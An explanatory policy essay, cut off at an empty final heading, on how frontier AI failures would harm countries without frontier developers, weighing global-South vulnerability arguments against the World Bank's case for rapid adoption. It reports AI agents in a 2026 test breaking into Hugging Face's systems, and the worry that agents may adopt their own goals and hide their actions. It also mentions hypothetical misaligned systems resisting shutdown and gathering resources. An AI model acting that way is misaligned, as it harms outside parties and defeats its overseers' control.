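# How harms from frontier AI failures would fall on countries without frontier developers

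## Which countries lack frontier developers, and what a frontier AI failure is

Companies in the United States and China build almost all of the most capable general-purpose AI models, known as frontier models. People in nearly every other country use these models, or depend on banks, hospitals and software that someone could attack with a model's help. If a frontier model caused large-scale harm, much of it could fall on countries whose governments had no say in how the model was trained, tested or released. How the harm would be distributed depends on which countries we count as lacking frontier developers and what we count as a failure.

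The clearest figures on who builds AI come from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a body of 40 experts that the UN General Assembly set up in 2025 to assess the evidence on AI without recommending policy. It counted 59 notable AI models from institutions in the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from the rest of the world. "Notable" is a looser standard than "frontier", so the 13 models overstate how much frontier development happens outside the United States and China. Computing power is even more concentrated. The United States had 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries had 10%. These shares are based on location, so a data centre that an American company runs outside both countries counts toward the 10%.

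Model counts vary by source, but the ratio of American to Chinese models hardly changes. AI News, reporting on Stanford University's yearly AI Index, gives 50 American and 30 Chinese models for the same year.

Private firms made 91% of the notable models, so those firms decide on safeguards and release. Even the American government mostly sees the test results that developers choose to share. Governments such as Kenya's or Peru's are further removed, since the companies are outside their jurisdiction.

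### Countries without a frontier developer

A frontier developer is a company that trains frontier models, and a non-developer country is one where no such company is based. Roughly 190 countries fit this definition, including both the Netherlands and Malawi, so the category is little help in predicting how a country would fare in a frontier AI failure.

Some rich countries without frontier developers have leverage over the AI chip supply chain. The Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits on chips, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists it among the single suppliers with 80% or more of a world market. South Korean firms make much of the fast memory that AI chips need, and Japanese firms supply materials and equipment to chip factories. Taiwan has the most leverage. According to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, one company there,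 TSMC, fabricates almost every leading AI chip, although its American expansion began operating in 2025. This leverage works slowly, because withholding a machine affects chips made in later years but doesn't affect a model that is already running.

India and Brazil, large middle-income states, have no comparable chokepoint. Their strength is their size, because foreign companies will accept some conditions to reach their customers. India also has its own projects on open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter, and it hosted the 2026 AI Impact Summit. Stanford HAI's world map shows a relatively high number of data centres in Brazil, but hosting a data centre does not give Brazil a say over the model that runs in it.

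Low-income countries and small island states have neither lever, so they take frontier models as developers offer them. The same map has no data for many African countries. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, according to UN trade and development figures that the panel cites.

The boundaries between these groups are not sharp. The United Arab Emirates has money and its own Falcon models but controls no link in the chip supply chain, and Russia has GigaChat and YandexGPT. The panel found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models, so a rich country that can pay for better repairs after a failure may still be unable to check a model beforehand.

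France is the hardest country to classify. In October 2026 the Paris company Mistral launched Large 4, an open-weight model with one trillion parameters, the numerical values that a model acquires in training. *Avec son nouveau modèle, Mistral place la France au troisième rang mondial* (Saillofest, 2026) ranked France third in the world for the power of its AI because of this model. However, the testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the preview version at 38 on its index, behind open models from four Chinese companies (Downing, 2026, *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*). The model improved with three more weeks of training. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) gives Mistral's own figure of 41% on a test of coding agents, level with a leading Chinese open model but well short of the 60.9% that Anthropic's Mythos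 5.1 scored. France therefore narrowly counts as a non-developer country, but unlike most of the others, it could keep a respectable substitute running if foreign suppliers cut it off.

Google DeepMind, which trains frontier models, has its head office in London but belongs to the American company Alphabet. Control seems a better test than location here, because what matters is who could have stopped a release and who would answer for the damage. Britain therefore counts as a country without a frontier developer, though an unusually well-informed one, because its government's AI Security Institute tests advanced models.

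### Four kinds of failure

A frontier AI failure is large-scale harm from a frontier model, caused by misuse, malfunction, loss of human control or sudden loss of service. The first three causes closely match categories in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of frontier AI risks written with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report sorts risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and systemic risks such as effects on jobs. Its chair, the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two bodies is slightly weaker evidence than agreement between bodies that don't share a leader.

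Misuse means a person uses a model to do harm. The panel cites an estimate that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their pictures turned into sexualised deepfakes, for example with phone apps. In a malfunction, the model gets something wrong without anyone intending harm. Machine translation to or from Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned smallpox into syphilis and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

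These examples show how each kind of harm works, but neither needs a frontier model. Cheaper tools can make deepfakes. The translation errors are evidence of a danger to patients, but they don't establish how many were harmed. The clearest evidence of dangerous ability in frontier models comes from computer security. The panel describes a model that found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system reputed to be among the most secure in the world. Once such a flaw is found, it can be repaired by defenders or exploited by attackers.

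Loss of control means that people can no longer dependably steer an AI system that acts by itself, keep it within limits or shut it down. The UN panel uses the term this way in a brief on an incident in the summer of 2026. During a test that OpenAI had begun, AI agents, meaning software that carries out tasks by itself, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the break-in to between May and July. In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio names three conditions that were all present in this case: a goal at odds with what people wanted, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it.

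Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) dispute that description in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the panel has presented a failure of company oversight as a technical mystery and pushed ordinary corporate liability aside. They have a point, and the panel partly concedes it. According to the United Nations summary, the panel's immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were missing. But the panel's deeper worry is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do, which better security practices at one company would not fix. People did halt the agents, so the episode was not a lasting loss of control. On either reading, the intrusion hit an outside party's systems.

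Users can suddenly lose service even when the model has not misbehaved. Nolan reports that in June 2026 an American export-control directive forced Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models for nearly three weeks.

Failures also differ in how far they spread. A national failure stays within one country, as when a health ministry adopts a faulty translation tool. A regional failure spreads through something that neighbouring countries share, such as a language or a payment system. The panel gives the example of an AI-powered scam in East Africa that works through mobile money in local languages. A global failure spreads through something that almost everyone uses, such as the Linux kernel, the core software on most of the world's servers. A frontier model has already turned publicly known flaws in the kernel into reliable methods for taking full control of a machine. Any kind of failure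 can occur at any of these scales. For example, a loss of service can be national, if a supplier cuts off one country, or global, if the supplier's own systems go down.

### Exposure and vulnerability

The same failure can harm one country much more than another because they differ in exposure, vulnerability or both. Exposure is the share of a country's people, systems or output that the failure would reach. Vulnerability is the share of that exposed portion that the country would lose, given its defences and means of recovery. Multiplying the two gives the share of the country's total people, systems or output that it would lose.

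Suppose an attack disables hospital software. A country where most hospitals run that software is highly exposed. If its staff can switch to paper records within an hour and engineers can restore the system by evening, its vulnerability is low and few patients suffer. Another country may have only three hospitals that use the software and no one who knows how to restore it. Its exposure is low, but its vulnerability is high because it loses nearly everything the attack reaches.

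Writers on the subject often conflate exposure with vulnerability. The panel, for instance, calls the global South "disproportionately exposed" and cites both its reliance on foreign software, which is exposure, and its limited means of coping, which is vulnerability. The two need different remedies. A government can reduce exposure by keeping a system away from its power stations, but reducing vulnerability requires other measures, such as training engineers to repair the stations.

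How exposed a country is also depends on how exposure is defined. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the extent to which an actor's people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. On that definition, a farmer who has never used AI is barely exposed. On a broader definition that counts anyone a failure would affect, the farmer is exposed if an attacker can use an AI model to shut down the bank that holds the farm's savings.

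### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

Saeri and colleagues also produced one of the more careful recent estimates of the odds. They asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three.

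Each expert rated only the risks they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, to show how likely each level was in the five years to September 2030. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to things such as democratic norms. The experts did this once assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective precautions.

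With no new precautions, the average expert gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The highest estimates were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities in AI systems and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. With precautions, both fell to about 12%, and none of the 24 fell below 5%. These percentages cannot be added up, because a single disaster could count under several risks. Nobody asked the experts how likely at least one catastrophe was.

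There are good reasons to think the figures are too high. The participants were specialists in AI risk, some of whom had put themselves forward, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that subject experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with proven records. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, though for a far worse event, with 800 million deaths instead of one million. The study is decent evidence that many people who work on these risks think a catastrophe this decade is quite possible, but weak evidence about whether the chance is 10%, 20% or perhaps 2%.

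The study is less useful for judging how the harm would be divided between countries. Europe and North America supplied 79% of its experts. The experts rated how vulnerable seven types of actor and 14 economic sectors were, finding users and the wider public the most vulnerable and computing infrastructure providers the least, but they did not compare countries. The thresholds are also absolute numbers, so they do not reflect how serious a disaster would be for a small state. Saint Kitts and Nevis has about 50,000 inhabitants and an annual output of little more than $1 billion. A failure that wiped out a year of that output would rate as "severe" for financial loss on the study's scale, one level below catastrophic.

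## The view that these countries would suffer most

Several groups of researchers expect poor countries without frontier developers to get the worst of a frontier AI failure. Their case has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Failures cross borders. In the words of the United Nations release on the Hugging Face break-in, "a local failure could spread across organisational and national boundaries".
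2. Defences and means of recovery are weakest outside the developer countries. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI writes of "limited local resilience and mitigation capacity" in the global South.
3. Those countries cannot inspect or correct the models. Most governments, according to the panel, depend on "systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local context".
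4. Therefore, the same failure costs them more. Segun, Adams and colleagues (2025), in *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*, call the risks to African communities "no less urgent, and potentially more severe", even though fewer Africans use AI.

The claim is that a poor country loses a larger share of what it has than a rich one does in the same failure, though the rich country may well lose more money.

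### Six harms in the global South

*Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed version of the case. Cecil Abungu coordinates the ILINA Program, a research group on AI governance. A Canadian think tank published the paper. He and his co-authors define "highly capable AI" as systems that do economically valuable work at least as well as people, which they expected within five to ten years. They examine how such systems would affect weaknesses that many poorer countries already have.

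Two of the six harms that Abungu and colleagues describe could be serious, but they would come from models working as designed, so they are not frontier AI failures. The first is economic loss. Many of these countries earn their income by selling cheap labour to the rest of the world. If software can handle telemarketing and IT support, and robots can later handle factory work, companies in rich countries have less reason to send the work abroad. The second is cultural subordination. Developers train models largely on Western text and then adjust them to human ratings. Abungu and colleagues cite a study that found a shift towards more secular answers between two OpenAI models and attributed it to such ratings. They doubt that retraining on local data would undo it.

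Deadlier armed conflict would count as misuse. Africa had about 31 conflicts involving a state in 2020, and more than 50 between non-state groups in 2017. Autonomous weapons could let small groups attack on a large scale. They also spare the attacker's own soldiers, which makes it politically easier to start a war. Abungu and colleagues argue that militias in poor countries could use such weapons even without much technical knowledge or computing power, because they don't need to build anything. Iran, Russia and the United Arab Emirates have already been accused of arming the sides in Sudan's war, smugglers move drones across borders, and prices are falling. This is a good argument, and it applies even more to open-weight models, which cost almost nothing to copy. The UN panel can't help check it, because the General Assembly restricted the panel's work to non-military uses.

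Proponents of this view argue that AI could entrench authoritarian rule because autocrats would depend less on people, who sometimes refuse to carry out repression. AI agents could watch dissidents around the clock, and an AI-controlled weapon would be less likely than a soldier to disobey out of conscience. Abungu and colleagues think governments would be most tempted to use AI this way in countries that were recently dictatorships. Only four Latin American countries were free of dictatorship in 1977, and about 25 of 45 African countries had lived under one-party or military rule by 1980. Courts, data protection laws and civil society groups are often too weak to prevent a return to such rule. Some of this is already happening with older technology. Ugandan police credited facial recognition cameras with helping them arrest more than 836 suspects, according to Segun and colleagues.

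The evidence on manipulation is weaker. Abungu and colleagues argue that a persuasive system would fool people in the global South more easily because they trust AI more and have had less schooling. They cite a survey that found more trust in Brazil, China, India and South Africa than in richer countries. But *Advancing a More Global Agenda for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Anthony, Sharma and Noor, 2024) cites a 2021 poll in which distrust of AI was highest in lower-income countries. Both surveys could be right, since the four countries with more trust are all middle-income. In that case, people in the poorest countries, who have the least schooling, may be the least inclined to believe a chatbot. Wealth doesn't guarantee protection either. The panel's examples of AI in elections include robocalls before a primary that cloned the voice of a sitting head of state.

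The last harm is catastrophe from misaligned systems, meaning systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend. Such a system might resist shutdown, gather resources and eventually cause mass death or even human extinction. Abungu and colleagues say that mass death in the global South would be "particularly unjust" because other countries built the technology and took most of the benefit. This is a claim about fairness. It does not show that these countries would suffer most, since the paper names no local weakness that would make the outcome worse there, and extinction would affect every country equally.

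### The African agenda

Segun and colleagues, a group of 25 researchers and practitioners, respond to similar worries with a plan for Africa. They found that only 26.8% of the African states for which they had data showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. Some African countries had computer incident response teams, but none had an AI safety institute. The group proposes policies that prioritise the human rights of the people most exposed to AI's social and economic harms, a safety institute for the continent, public education about AI, and a yearly African Union forum. It also proposes an early warning system, with tests of AI models in at least 25 African languages.

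The examples of harm cited for this view are poor evidence of how much more damage a frontier model would do, though they strongly suggest that people will use whatever tools they have to stir up existing conflicts. AI-altered audio clips circulated during Kenya's 2022 election, and deepfakes inflamed ethnic hatred during Ethiopia's Tigray war, but both ended before OpenAI released ChatGPT. In a later case, before Ghana's presidential election, a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments on its own social media posts, and OpenAI banned its accounts.

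The sources behind this view also overlap. Segun and colleagues cite the paper by Abungu and colleagues when they say that the risks are potentially more severe in Africa, and Abungu is a co-author of the agenda. Another co-author, Tegawendé Bissyandé, sits on the UN panel. This overlap doesn't make the claim wrong, but it means the three publications are not independent findings.

### Seizures of power

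Some people who hold this view argue that whoever controls the most capable models gains influence over economic production, what people read and how a state uses force. They think a small group could use that influence to take power, and they expect this to happen first in a country that uses frontier AI but doesn't develop it.

One reason is that developers design their safeguards around the law and politics of their home country. A model that refuses to help with a coup in Washington might still help with one abroad. Proponents point to Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of War, in which they say the company insisted on protecting Americans, but not foreigners, from mass surveillance. Another reason is that a government that runs its ministries and army on a foreign model has no substitute if the supplier sides with a rival faction. The supplier, or its government, might do so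 in return for minerals, market access or diplomatic support.

Proponents also cite precedents. The United Fruit Company, an American business with vast landholdings in Guatemala, helped bring about the 1954 coup there. More recently, press reports described Huawei technicians helping officials in Uganda and Zambia track political opponents, which Huawei denied. Proponents argue that once a method had worked in one country, someone could use it in another, and eventually in the developer's own.

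The precedents show foreign companies meddling where institutions were weak, though it is less clear that AI-assisted coups would begin there. Soldiers in Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger took power between 2020 and 2023 by ordinary means, so the risk of a coup in such places is already high. But their armies rely more on people than on software, which leaves less for an AI system to take over. Richer states will probably be the first to reach the level of automation needed to replace soldiers with obedient machines. The developer's staff, and perhaps its government, also have the earliest access to a new model, which makes the home country a plausible place for a first attempt. The prediction is more convincing for surveillance, where the tools are cheap and already in use.

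### Defences that arrive late

Many people who work on AI policy accept that some harmful models will be released whatever the rules, so they think societies should get better at withstanding and repairing the damage. Those who believe countries without frontier developers would suffer most agree, but they worry that developers and regulators will treat better defences in rich countries as permission to release riskier models everywhere.

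Defences against these harms depend on things that take decades to build. A country needs engineers who can restart a power grid, clean water and vaccination programmes in case of an engineered disease, officials who know whom to call at a developer, and institutions that people believe in an emergency. Suppose a group sets up a digital bank in a poor region and attackers with AI tools keep robbing it. A bank in a rich country would hire a security firm, but these founders may give up. The region would then keep using cash until a foreign company sells it a protected system that it then depends on.

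But a defence that is hard to invent may still be easy to copy. After the attacks of September 2001, airports around the world adopted similar security checks. The panel's account of computer security in 2026 gives some support to each side. In April, frontier developers gave their best models for finding software flaws only to a select group of technology companies, financial institutions and other organisations, so most defenders in poor countries had to wait. Yet the fixes spread quickly. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that month, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025, and anyone who updates the browser gets those fixes free. Delay therefore seems to be a real problem for hospitals, power grids and access to defensive models, but much less so for software that updates itself.

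Those who make this argument offer it tentatively. They concede that in some places so few people have technical skills that local misuse may be rare, even though an attack would do great damage. This lack of skills offers only limited protection, because attackers can work from another country.

### What the UN panel's finding rests on

The most authoritative support for this view is the panel's statement, in its July 2026 report, that the global South is "disproportionately vulnerable to AI misuse risks". The only source it gives is *SeeGULL Multilingual* (Bhutani, Robinson and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 25,861 stereotypes in 20 languages. A language model suggested pairings of nationalities or regions with traits, and people in 23 countries then identified which were stereotypes.

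The researchers used this material to write 4,600 questions to test four models. A question might describe someone as "orderly" and ask whether the person is Bahraini, Japanese, Mozambican or Somali, with "unsure" as another option. GPT-4 Turbo chose the stereotype 43.0% of the time in the original languages and 33.6% in English translation. Gemini Pro chose it slightly less often in the original languages (39.7%) than in English (41.8%).

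This is useful work on bias, but it doesn't measure how well any country withstands fraud, cyberattacks or disinformation. The participating countries include France and Italy as well as Kenya and Thailand, and Bhutani and colleagues don't compare their defences. They come closest in the introduction, where they remark that simple attacks in other languages can break a model's safeguards. Just before the sentence about misuse, the panel says that AI systems reflect few of the world's languages and cultures. The dataset would suit that claim much better, so the reference may be in the wrong place.

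The panel returns to the subject in its chapter on security and cites works on "artificial intelligence colonialism", AI's water use and the supply of critical minerals. Those subjects have more to do with the burdens of producing AI than with a country's ability to cope with an attack.

The finding could still be true. Elsewhere the panel cites more relevant research, which found that models produce unsafe answers more readily in low-resource languages. But the panel also says that evidence on AI's effects comes mainly from high-income, English-speaking settings. That leaves little basis for a confident comparison between the global South and everywhere else.

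### How well the argument holds

Evidence partly supports the premise that failures cross borders. Frontier models have found serious flaws in software used worldwide, but the Hugging Face break-in only spread from one company to another. Large-scale harm spreading between countries is a reasonable inference but has not been documented.

The available measurements of weak defences, such as the 26.8% figure, count institutions and activities. A country without specialists would probably recover more slowly, but neither Abungu and colleagues nor the panel compares the harm the same AI incident did in a rich country and a poor one.

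The premise about inspection and correction has the best support. Anthony and colleagues describe how Tanzania's government wanted AI to help it decide which roads to repair, but existing systems had been trained on smooth American and European roads, while more than 95% of Tanzania's are partially paved dirt roads. The government therefore worked with researchers to train a system from scratch. A country can do that for a small, specialised system, but very few could do it for a frontier model. Complaining to technology companies also achieves little, because their regional offices mostly handle sales and local operations, while the staff responsible for policy and safety work at headquarters. Open-weight models are a partial exception because local engineers can alter them, although anyone else can also remove their safeguards.

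Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion doesn't quite follow. A country's loss depends on its exposure as well as its vulnerability, and the premises establish only that its exposure is above zero. Suppose a failure reaches 60% of a rich country's economy and destroys a tenth of that, while it reaches 10% of a poor country's economy and destroys half of that. The rich country loses 6% of its output and the poor country loses 5%. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that light use of technology doesn't make up for weak defences. That premise is easy to accept for an engineered pandemic, which would reach people whether or not they use computers, but not for an attack on cloud software.

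Rich non-developer countries fit the argument badly. The Netherlands is no more able than Malawi to order an American company to withdraw a model, but it has engineers and working hospitals and can borrow money, so the premise about weak defences fails there. The Dutch are still at a disadvantage compared with an equally rich country with its own developer, and they may even lose proportionally more than Malawi in some failures because they rely heavily on digital systems. The argument applies mainly to poor countries with weak institutions. Abungu and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they leave Singapore out of the global South although it has no frontier developer.

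### Whether present harms should come first

Critics argue that attention to future disasters comes at the expense of people whom AI is hurting now. Anthony and colleagues write that the main AI risks in the global South today have less to do with systemic failures than with "long-standing patterns of extraction, exclusion, or marginalization". For instance, contract workers in Kenya, India and the Philippines review hundreds of items a day for AI companies. Some of the material is horrific, and the workers often get little or no counselling. A government with only a handful of AI specialists could reasonably assign them to these current harms.

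Abungu and colleagues accept that poverty, conflict and weak institutions already absorb most of these governments' attention. They reply mainly that governments that want any influence must seek it while developers are still building powerful systems. Once a system is available online, people can get around a national ban with virtual private networks, as they do in China, and the data centres that run the system may be in another country. Abungu and colleagues recommend expert groups that study highly capable AI in particular, national policies that address it, and coalitions that put pressure on developers and Western governments. Rapid progress has strengthened the case for acting early. The panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Still, Abungu and colleagues explain when influence would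 be possible but give less reason to think that a small, poor country would have any.

A second reply is that present and future harms often have the same remedy. A court that can stop unlawful surveillance can protect people from cameras now and from AI agents later. Segun and colleagues build their agenda on this idea, defining AI safety to include lost jobs and environmental damage as well as catastrophe. But the remedies are not always the same. An institute that tests frontier models for signs of loss of control won't help a content moderator in Nairobi. Abungu and colleagues acknowledge that AI expertise and money are scarce in these countries, so a government that follows their advice will have fewer specialists left to work on problems like the moderator's.

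## The view that being left out of AI is the greater danger

A government with only a few AI specialists could also have them put AI to use instead of studying frontier risks or policing present harms. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) argues for this choice. Indermit Gill, the bank's chief economist, writes in the foreword that developing countries should leave rich countries to agonise over whether AI will "one day doom humanity". He thinks the danger for developing countries is adopting AI too late. Britain was about four times as rich per person as India when the Industrial Revolution began, and ten times as rich by the end of the twentieth century. The comparison is a little unfair because Britain ruled India for much of that time, and Indians had little control over their own industrial policy.

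Gill also thinks there is less time than before. Steam power took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40, and computers and the internet 20. ChatGPT got half its traffic from middle-income countries within six months of its launch. This suggests few middle-income countries will be shut out of AI altogether. They are more likely to use it for small tasks, such as drafting emails, while firms elsewhere reorganise around it.

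### Adopt, adapt, then advance

The World Bank recommends three steps. A country first adopts tools that already exist. It then adapts them to its own languages, laws and working conditions, the step from which the bank expects the largest benefits. Later, if ever, it advances the technology by building frontier models. Few countries will reach the third step, because the largest American AI companies planned to spend more than $750 billion on infrastructure in 2026, which exceeds Argentina's yearly output.

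Adopting AI is often not enough to get good results, as Tanzania's government found when it wanted to use AI to assess dirt roads. In Nigeria, a medical tool trained on data from rich countries recommended far too many laboratory tests. Another tool, which screens for diabetic eye disease, rejected more than a fifth of nurses' pictures because the lighting in the clinics differed from that in its training images.

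The World Bank thinks "small AI" is enough for most needs. The term covers models with few parameters, models that do a single task, and large models that people can reach from a basic phone. A model with up to about 10 billion parameters can run on a phone or laptop without internet access, while one with more than 100 billion usually needs a data centre. Small models have improved quickly. The smallest model about as capable as the first ChatGPT had 540 billion parameters in 2022, but by 2024 a model with 3.8 billion was about as capable.

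Some of these tools have done well in tests:

- Nuru, which runs offline on a phone, diagnosed diseased leaves more accurately than agricultural extension officers.
- Cough Against TB, developed in India, flagged nine in ten people who had tuberculosis. (That figure alone doesn't tell us how many healthy people it also flagged.)
- Rori teaches mathematics by text message. In a randomised trial in Ghana, two half-hour sessions a week for eight months produced nearly a year's worth of extra learning, for about $5 per student.

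However, Rori runs on a large model in the cloud. It is cheap and needs little from the user's phone, but its lessons would stop if the model's supplier cut off access, while Nuru would keep working. The label "small AI" covers both tools, although this difference would matter a great deal in a frontier AI failure.

The successes are also a small sample. The World Bank cites a review that began with 9,762 studies of AI in digital health and found only 17 with causal evidence on health, quality of care or efficiency in poor settings. Results outside health are mixed too. An AI adviser for small businesses in Kenya helped those that were already doing well but hurt weaker ones, apparently because their owners followed generic advice that didn't suit their businesses.

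### What the growth claim rests on

The report's best-known claim is that AI could let developing countries do in a decade what might otherwise take a century. Gill must be writing about expertise rather than income, because an economy growing at 4.1% a year becomes about 56 times larger in a century, and doing that in ten years would require growth of almost 50% a year. Training enough doctors, teachers and farm advisers takes generations, and AI might spread some of what they know much sooner. That is plausible for particular services, but the support for it consists of examples like those above.

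The growth estimates are far more modest. Several use a method from the economist Daron Acemoglu, which multiplies AI's cost saving on the tasks it affects by those tasks' share of the economy. If AI makes some tasks 15% cheaper and those tasks account for 4% of output, productivity rises by 0.6%. Acemoglu estimates a gain of 0.66% over ten years for the United States. Other economists assume larger savings or more affected tasks and get larger gains. The savings are uncertain. The World Bank lists studies with gains of 6% to 88%, and the 88% comes from a survey of how productive programmers felt.

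In the World Bank's most optimistic case, AI raises the average growth that developing countries can sustain during the 2020s from 4.1% to 4.9% a year, and that of advanced economies from 1.2% to 3.6%, an increase three times as large. The Bank attributes about two-thirds of the difference in productivity gains to lower adoption in developing countries, and the rest to their having fewer jobs that AI can affect. This is its main argument for adopting AI quickly, though it warns readers to treat the figures cautiously.

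Forecasts for the 2030s depend just as much on assumptions. Digital Watch's *World Bank says AI may reshape global growth trajectory* describes an optimistic scenario in which global growth that decade is the strongest since the 1970s, and a less optimistic one in which AI doesn't fully reverse the current slowdown. According to Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026), the bank's hopes for a boom also depend on investment in clean energy and on closer regional trade.

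Benefiting from AI requires electricity, internet access, skills and working institutions. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools lack regular electricity and 89% of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text. Of the world's 25 low-income countries, only Rwanda has published a national AI strategy. The countries with the most to gain from AI therefore seem the least able to benefit from it, as the World Bank acknowledges.

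### The UN panel's brief

In November 2026 the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI partly supported this approach in a brief on how countries can build AI capacity. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports the panel's advice that countries can develop narrow systems for particular tasks or adapt open-weight models, and can "sidestep many AI risks" while they prepare to benefit. The panel found that data and its governance have the most reuse value but attract the least investment. It is more cautious than Gill because it considers the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models uncertain.

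The brief calls for effective guardrails on frontier models before and during deployment, so it does not tell poor countries to ignore frontier risks. A country that chooses a narrow model avoids some malfunctions, and it avoids a sudden loss of service if it runs the model itself, but it remains open to attacks made with frontier models. "Many" risks is therefore about right, if it is not taken to mean "most of the harm". The panel's briefs go through less scientific scrutiny than its yearly reports, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

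Access to AI isn't enough either. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the UN's summary, notes large performance gaps in many underrepresented languages and recommends tests developed with native speakers. The panel and the World Bank agree that a country needs people who can tell whether a tool works locally.

### Being passed by

The invisibility hypothesis takes the fear of exclusion further, holding that advanced AI may bypass the global South, leaving people there neither its main victims nor its beneficiaries. The World Bank describes a market failure that could have this effect. A tool for poor people may never repay its cost, however cheap it is to run, because its users can't pay for the value it creates. Adapting a model to a small African language may not earn enough either, so companies don't do it.

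Meanwhile, rich countries may need less from poor ones. One large online freelance platform reported that jobs outsourced to developing countries fell by 39% in 2025, but other studies find no measurable effect or suggest outsourcing could grow. In the World Bank's baseline scenario, the gap between rich and developing countries in the share of people using AI widens from 24 percentage points in 2025 to 46 in 2035.

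However, current use doesn't suggest that the global South is invisible. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) cites figures from the panel's brief showing that 16.2% of working-age people there used generative AI between April and June 2026, compared with 28.8% in the global North. The gap is large, but a sixth of working-age people is still a substantial share. The hypothesis fits the poorest countries better than India or Brazil. Even in the poorest countries, it concerns who gains from AI, and being ignored as a market doesn't protect a country from attackers.

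Technology companies make a more optimistic version of the argument. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wants AI to spread faster in poorer countries. Microsoft would profit from this because it sells cloud computing and AI services, and in December 2025 it announced a $17.5 billion investment in Indian data centres. This commercial interest doesn't refute his argument, but it is a reason to look for evidence from sources with less to gain. The World Bank is a better source in this respect, although a Google executive sat on the advisory panel for its report alongside ministers from countries such as Morocco and Nigeria.

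### Weighing delay against catastrophe

People who hold this view argue that poor countries should go ahead with AI because delay means lost lives and income now, while a catastrophic failure may never happen. But Yoshua Bengio, the UN panel's co-chair, says in Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) that science can't currently guarantee that increasingly capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm.

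A rough calculation shows when the inference holds. If a developing country could grow by 4.9% a year with AI and 4.1% without it, staying out for ten years would mean giving up output worth about 58% of what it produces in a year today. If AI added only 0.1 percentage points to annual growth, the World Bank's lowest estimate for advanced economies, the loss would be about 7% of a year's output.

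On the other side is the chance of a major failure during the decade, multiplied by the *extra* damage the country would suffer because it had adopted AI. Damage that would happen anyway, as in an engineered pandemic, is the same on both sides and cancels out. Staying out is better only if the extra damage exceeds these amounts:

| Chance of a major failure in the decade | Extra damage needed if AI adds 0.8 points of growth | Extra damage needed if AI adds 0.1 points |
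|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.9 years of output | 4 months of output |
| 10% | 5.8 years | 8 months |
| 2% | 29 years | 3.5 years |

If the optimistic estimate of the boost from AI is right, adoption is the better choice unless it exposes the country to a ruinous loss, but if the pessimistic estimate is right, a bad but imaginable disaster could outweigh the benefit. The gain is therefore uncertain, as the loss is, and it could be close to zero in a country where most clinics have no electricity.

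The calculation assumes that the country catches up immediately after ten years. If it stayed behind, the loss from delay would be larger. In a World Bank model of Poland's economy, late adopters never recover some of the gains. The calculation also leaves out the benefits of waiting, as tools get cheaper and other countries discover which ones fail. The price of output at the level of the first ChatGPT fell from about $20 per million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) in late 2022 to $0.07 two years later. A poor country may also want to avoid a large loss more than the averages imply, since it can't easily borrow to recover.

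In the table, the chance of failure is also outside the country's control. That is reasonable for Malawi, because its decision not to use AI would hardly change what American and Chinese companies build. It is less clearly so for developing countries as a group, which had more than half the users of ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini in 2025. Together, they could perhaps make better safeguards a condition of using these products.

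Governments can adopt some uses of AI and delay others. The case against delay is strong for tuberculosis screening on an offline phone, which may save lives and adds almost nothing to the damage a frontier AI failure could do. The case is much weaker for handing the national payment system to agents that run on one foreign model, because that could add a great deal to the damage.

### Exposure and dependence

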